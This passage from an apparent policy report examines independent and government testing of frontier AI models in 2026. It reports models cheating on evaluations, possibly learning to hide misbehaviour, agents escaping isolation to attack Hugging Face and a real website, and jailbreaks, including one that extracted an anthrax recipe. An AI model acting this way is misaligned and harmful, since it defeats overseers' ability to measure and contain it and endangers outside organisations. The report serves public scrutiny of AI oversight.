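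If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, the same test runs would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold under METR's standard method and far above it under either alternative. An accreditor would find little fault with METR's conduct, since METR reported all three figures and warned readers not to rely on any of them. Testers lack an agreed rule for scoring cheating and enough long tasks to keep a few disputed attempts from deciding the result.

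METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this behaviour and was willing to report it, the company would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed better behaved, because training might only have taught it to avoid detection. In METR's view, no ordinary pre-release test can show whether such a model has improved or has only learned to hide its misbehaviour, because finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

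OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR said that both sides understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. It also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

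The time testers have and the stage at which they get access can limit a test as much as measurement does. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, an earlier model, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works across many kinds of request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI then said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance about the released version, because the government's finding was about a version OpenAI had since changed.

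### Tests that reached real organisations

A poorly contained test can also cause harm. On 29 July 2026 Irregular told OpenAI that a mistake in setting up its test environment had given models access to the public internet during cyber exercises. The exercises should have been isolated, and the models had been told that they were. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the following week that one model had broken into a real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. UK AISI reported separate incidents from runs in which it had deliberately left internet access on.

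Irregular paused the evaluations, and the owners of the affected systems were notified. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular's audit was still running but had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Irregular also began writing a guide to containing cyber tests. OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, who monitors a run, what should stop it, and how testers report an incident.

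The risk arises partly because testers doing the job properly switch off the model's safeguards and, in a realistic cyber exercise, tell it to attack something. A mistake in the setup can do more damage when the model is more capable. Containment is also easier to accredit than a test method. An assessor could inspect the network before a run, confirm that nothing inside it can reach a real system, and check that someone with the authority to stop the run will be monitoring it. An accreditor could require these checks now, whereas agreement on how to score a model that cheats is a long way off.

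### The Hugging Face inquiry

The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part over several days. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI and the researchers planned a two-day visit that grew to six days over three trips. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

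Three people did the on-site work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones is not a neutral source, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators themselves made these admissions.

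OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their judgment calls in drafting and redacting were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone to have this influence. METR had said in June that it changed nothing about its tone for OpenAI, but by August it had made such changes.

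### The evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have tried to write the missing rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter on evaluators who work inside developers. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

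In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories ask for five things:

- **Independence.** No frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should bring in more than one organisation and let them say publicly where they disagree.
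- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. Companies could redact material only temporarily and for listed reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their findings embarrass the company.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and talk to staff one to one.

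Many of the signatories run or work for evaluators, so they are partly asking for better terms for themselves. But the conditions address problems that had already appeared, such as the missing transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry. The signatories also name AEF-1 as an example of the standard they want, and cite its early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum.

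A developer need not accept any of this, and an evaluator can adopt AEF-1 without an outside body checking its claim. Critics also doubt that the evaluators are as independent as they say. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

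Better drafting could close most of the gaps Bak-Coleman lists. For instance, a rule could bar anyone who has worked for the developer in the past two years, though this would shrink an already small pool of testers. His objection about future access is harder to answer because, as METR and Redwood conceded, evaluators will have a reason to be gentle as long as developers choose whom to invite. Disclosure forms can't remove that incentive.

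The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants the law to require audits. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, cited in earlier sections for its four levels of assurance, as the institute's founding framework. The institute has since piloted one way to give auditors secure access to non-public information. A legal requirement would guarantee evaluators some work, but it would not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

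### From pledge to practice

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, developers promised to go further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access".

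On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, who qualifies to carry them out or what a company must let reviewers see.

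Companies and evaluators had to negotiate those details. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees observe the embedded teams at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and that it left conclusions and publication decisions to evaluators it already knew. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over full reports.

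Anthropic was the first of the two to give an evaluator employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and much wider access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

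OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the Apollo team at OpenAI.

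| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
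| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves employees in advance; if others get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

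Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic invited METR and agreed on the terms with it.

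OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

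The terms for reporting conversations are a particular weakness. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than independent assessment.

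Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The public evidence does not settle who is right. The evaluators' letter asks for protection from retaliation only for evaluators, but evaluators who depend on candid interviews also need employees to feel safe talking to them.

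None of OpenAI's four assessments is a compliance audit, a gap that thezvi also points out. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI nevertheless says that the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, because the accord doesn't specify what form a review must take. The accord was still voluntary in early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), so each signatory can decide for itself what counts as keeping its promise.

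## The US national centre and government testing before release

The White House accord leaves companies to find their own examiners. The US government also has its own testers, in a small centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer does not have to act on what they find.

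### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government testing guidelines, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the centre's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024.

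In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre's core work had barely changed. It still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to lead the government's assessments of national-security risks from AI. The administration also asked regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which could give test results some legal weight without giving the centre any power of its own.

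The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, and pushed him out after four days. He had given up Anthropic equity to take the job. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

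Burns had given up his financial stake, as a conflict-of-interest rule would normally require. If past employment at a developer also disqualifies someone, a national evaluator loses access to many of the people who know frontier models best.

In the autumn of 2026 the centre changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

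### What the agreements give the centre

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware wrote that the five agreements covered every major American frontier developer, although Meta was not included.

The agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* let the centre evaluate a model before its public release and continue studying it afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join an evaluation through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

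Private evaluators can also get a model without safeguards, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is harder for them to match the government's testing in classified settings. Suppose a tester asks Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, how to make a nerve agent more stable, and Heron proposes an unusual additive. A private chemist might not know whether the idea works. A government chemist with the right clearance could compare it with secret research without revealing that research to the developer or anyone else.

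By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's total includes models already on sale, so it does not show how often the centre tested a model early enough to affect its launch. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". The centre reports its findings to the company, which decides what to do about them.

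The centre runs on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British government spends on its equivalent. The Associated Press calls the centre tiny and reports that staff have left. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Published methods and unpublished results

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. By November, according to the Associated Press, it had stopped publishing its research.

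The centre still publishes guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. It wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. An outside evaluator can use documents like these to design a test, but a hospital or a state regulator can't use them to find out whether a particular model passed one.

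Some figures have come out through a private partner, Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers and has worked with the centre since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first benchmark from the partnership, a chemistry test named DualChem. Earlier chemistry tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem has 600 questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but whose answers could also help someone make a weapon. They cover areas such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

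Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models also assessed how dangerous each question was, and their assessments often differed from the experts'. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

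The finding about refusals is probably the more useful one, because it identifies something developers can fix. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence of uplift than Scale's description suggests, because they measure only the model's performance. To measure uplift, a tester has to compare people working with the model against similar people working without it. DualChem also doesn't replace the missing reports, since Scale published it as a general test and not as the government's verdict on a new model.

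### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The announcement alarmed officials. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), it also led the White House, which had resisted safety measures, to back some of them.

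Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that both the final order and a draft from May ruled out compulsory approval. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Trump called off a signing ceremony because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

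Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the procedure. Suppose Heron's developer suspects the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks.

1. The developer can ask the government whether Heron is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
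2. If Heron is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases Heron to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government. These might include a power company that wants to find the holes in its own systems before attackers can use the model.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The testing covers only cyber abilities. A model with mediocre hacking ability would not be a covered model, even if it could help someone culture a pathogen.

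Trump's order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the process and requires them to consult several officials, including the head of NIST. CAISI had announced its five agreements four weeks earlier. Those agreements continue, so a developer may now have to deal with two sets of federal testers, one of which covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking.

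The NSA can share its assessment with the developer, but the order gives it no way to stop a release. Trump also expressly declined to authorise any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the NSA concluded that Heron could shut down a regional power grid, the developer could still release it the next morning.

Lawyers nevertheless told clients to take the process seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the order creates extensive procedures for a voluntary process, including the classified tests and the review window. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and warns that the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. A large developer might find it awkward to refuse a review that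 its competitors had accepted, particularly if it sells to the government.

Critics wanted a law requiring reviews. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley used the order to promote a bill under which the Energy Department would run compulsory reviews of advanced AI. He had introduced the bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal the previous September.

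### The August framework

Trump gave the agencies until 1 August, 60 days, to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as a set of voluntary assessments of how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, in line with the order.

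The next day officials briefed companies on it in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

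Trump had told the agencies to design the framework with developers. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, people familiar with the plans told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). It is also unclear how finished the document was. The White House called the work complete, but a day later *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the companies as reviewing a current draft.

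Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and a developer can ignore the test results. Outsiders don't know how capable a model has to be to be covered, who runs each test, or how a developer could dispute a finding. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would suggest some role for CAISI.

This lack of information hurts some companies more than others. A small developer that was not involved has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it can't read about. The government and the participating developers also choose who gets a powerful model early, which could give a security company a valuable advantage over competitors that have to wait. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

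A developer can decline to take part or release against advice, so The Next Web overstated the case when it called the combination of secret tests, secret thresholds and a 30-day preview a de facto gate. The process could still become one if insurers, large customers or federal buyers began to expect every serious model to have been through it. OSHA's favoured laboratories gained a similar hold on the electrical testing market, although no law named them as the only ones allowed.

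### Bills to write the centre into law

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. A commerce secretary renamed it on his own authority, and a future secretary could change its work or close it.

Two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. The centre would write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems and track the technology's progress. Separately, NIST would work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation on a testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate systems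 together.

An authorisation only sets a ceiling on funding, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The draft also leaves testing by the centre voluntary, so even with ten times the money, the centre would depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

The centre was a small part of the bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with sections on frontier models, jobs, cybersecurity and research. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* places the centre at the front, next to definitions of terms such as "independent verification organization". The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models, although they could still regulate models in use. Several members of both parties supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against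 it within hours.

The sponsors released the text as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. They later introduced the part on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That part became the FRONTIER Act.

A narrower bill, House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, is described by them as a way to find and reduce AI risks and improve coordination between government and industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and a group called SeedAI have endorsed it. The committee's summary records no vote on the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is drafted for the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals that has not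 passed by then has to start again.

### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most powerful models whether or not their developers agree. He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

Under the plan MeriTalk describes, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend once by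 another 30.

Suppose the NSA finds that Heron gives too much help with a pathogen and recommends stronger filters. The developer would generally have to install them before deploying the model. But if the government didn't finish its review in time, the developer could deploy it without waiting.

| | CAISI's agreements | June order and August framework | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
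| Who is in charge of the review | CAISI, with help from other agencies | NSA decides which models are covered | NSA, under Commerce Department regulations |
| Dangers | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Does the developer have to take part? | No | No | Yes, for covered models |
| Time | No fixed period announced | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
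| If testers find a serious danger | Developer decides what to do | Developer decides what to do | Developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations |

Gottheimer's bill would combine two jobs that FedRAMP keeps separate: finding a product's weaknesses and deciding whether to accept them. The NSA would measure what Heron can do and, through its recommendations, determine what would make Heron safe enough to release. The second job involves judging how much risk the public should bear, and an intelligence agency has no special expertise in that.

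The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Gottheimer introduced it with less than two months left in the session, and he was already talking about what the next Congress could do.

### Whether private testers could do the work instead

Gottheimer argues that outside groups can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He also thinks a voluntary system works only with willing companies. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed how well a responsible developer could cooperate with the government, but that nobody could count on every developer to do the same.

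He has a point about capacity, since METR and Redwood had only three people on site for the Hugging Face investigation. The government's own centre is not well staffed either, and the bill would use a different agency, the NSA. The NSA clearly knows about hacking, but it may not have the biologists to judge whether Heron's advice on growing a virus would work, so it would probably have to borrow them from elsewhere in government.

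Figures in Emma Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) suggest that the shortage is wider than either side admits. Hatheway writes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the developers. A government that wanted to test every important model would have to recruit from the same small group as METR and compete with employers that pay much more than either of them. Hatheway proposes that government and philanthropy fund a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources.

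The need for security clearances is a weaker argument against private testers. The government already gives clearances to employees of private contractors, and it could do the same for a few evaluators and let them work in its secure facilities. Evaluators without clearances can't compare a model's answers with secret weapons research, which is a good reason to keep some tests inside government, but there is little reason to exclude them from testing whether a model deceives its users or cheats on its tasks.

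### Delay

The window in the June order fell from 90 days to 30, partly because Trump feared that review would slow American companies. Gottheimer chose the same 30 days for his bill, with the extension. Responding to the charge that he would stifle innovation, he said the aim is to "safely deploy AI, and win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

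Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. This is generous compared with what private testers have had, but it may still be too short to find a problem, wait for a fix and test it, which UK AISI could not properly do with GPT-5.5.

The burden on a developer would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. A company that made four such changes a year would have a model under review for 120 to 240 days of the year, though it could use some of that time for its own tests and other preparations. If the regulations counted only a new model or a large jump in ability, the burden would be far lighter, but a developer could then raise a model's abilities through a series of smaller changes without triggering a review.

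The deadline protects developers from an agency that delays their applications, as OSHA did with MET Laboratories for about 15 years. But with a deadline, a shortage of testers could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If several companies submitted models in the same month and the NSA could handle only some of them, the rest would be released unexamined once the deadline passed. Congress could avoid this by giving the NSA enough staff, or by allowing a model's release only after the agency had at least completed a short set of core tests.

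### Secrecy

Testers have good reasons to keep some details private. A developer that has seen the questions can train a model to do well on them, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could show attackers how to do it. Max Fenkell of Scale gives the first reason for keeping the company's DualChem questions private. Scale still told the public how many questions there were, what they covered, how many models it had tested and how the models did.

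Both the testing procedure and the results are secret. The White House could keep the tests classified but publish the rules: which abilities make a model covered, how long a review takes, who conducts it and how to appeal. The Associated Press draws a comparison with federal car crash tests, whose results are shared with the public.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thinks this follows from treating AI safety as a national security issue. In his view, the administration's approach favours executive discretion and draws attention away from AI's risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. Neither the June order nor Gottheimer's bill does much to address those risks.

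A developer that disagrees with a secret finding can ignore it under a voluntary scheme, but under the American AI Security Act it might have to rebuild part of its product because of evidence that its own engineers lacked the clearance to see. NVLAP gives a laboratory thirty days to appeal before it loses its accreditation. A developer facing an NSA recommendation would also need a way to appeal, probably to cleared judges or technical experts who could read the evidence on its behalf.

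### Independence from industry and politics

Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. Hatheway objects that an independent evaluator would not describe its job this way, and that voluntary agreements leave the centre open to influence from the companies it tests. Her conclusion seems too strong, since she offers no example of the centre softening a result. But the centre has the same problem METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. A developer that dislikes the centre's findings can stop supplying unreleased models, and the centre can't force it to resume.

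A compulsory review would remove this pressure, because the developer could not withhold the model. It would not remove pressure from politicians, and there are already signs of that at the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Some critics fear that the White House could alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. No one has shown that the White House has changed a result, but the centre no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

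Moving the work to the NSA would leave it under the president, who appoints the agency's director. The NSA also has its own interests. Its staff break into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so they might want to use a model that excels at finding unknown weaknesses in software, as well as contain it.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would review Anthropic's next model and recommend changes that Anthropic would have to make before release.

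## The UK: a government evaluator and a separate plan for private assurance

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same work as the American centre, but it has far more money and still publishes results. It also depends on voluntary access to models, mostly from companies in another country. Separately, the British government has begun planning how private AI assessors could prove they are competent.

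### Testing by agreement

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of producing evidence and technical tools for policy and regulation. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists testing advanced models, before and after release, as the first of the institute's three functions. The institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express.

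Developers give UK AISI access to their models by agreement. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. AISI said in 2024 that its first-year work concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best models available. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing.

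The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused their direct requests, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. UK AISI reports such failures to the developer, which tries to fix them. The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

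Its published work also covers persuasion, whether models would sabotage safety research, and how well developers' internal monitoring catches misbehaviour. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol was not limited to METR's tasks.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that UK AISI neither approves nor bans models. If its experts got the anthrax recipe out of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, they could tell the developer and British ministers, but the developer could still release Heron. UK AISI also does not accredit private testers. Anyone can use Inspect, its free testing software, without UK AISI checking their competence.

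### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker may have to chain dozens of steps across many computers. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this.

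AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who paid for more computing might get further.

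In other ways the test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against reading much into this failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. That caution proved justified in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

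The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. With ten attempts each, two equally able versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is firmer, because one success is enough to show that a model can do the task.

### Agents on the live internet

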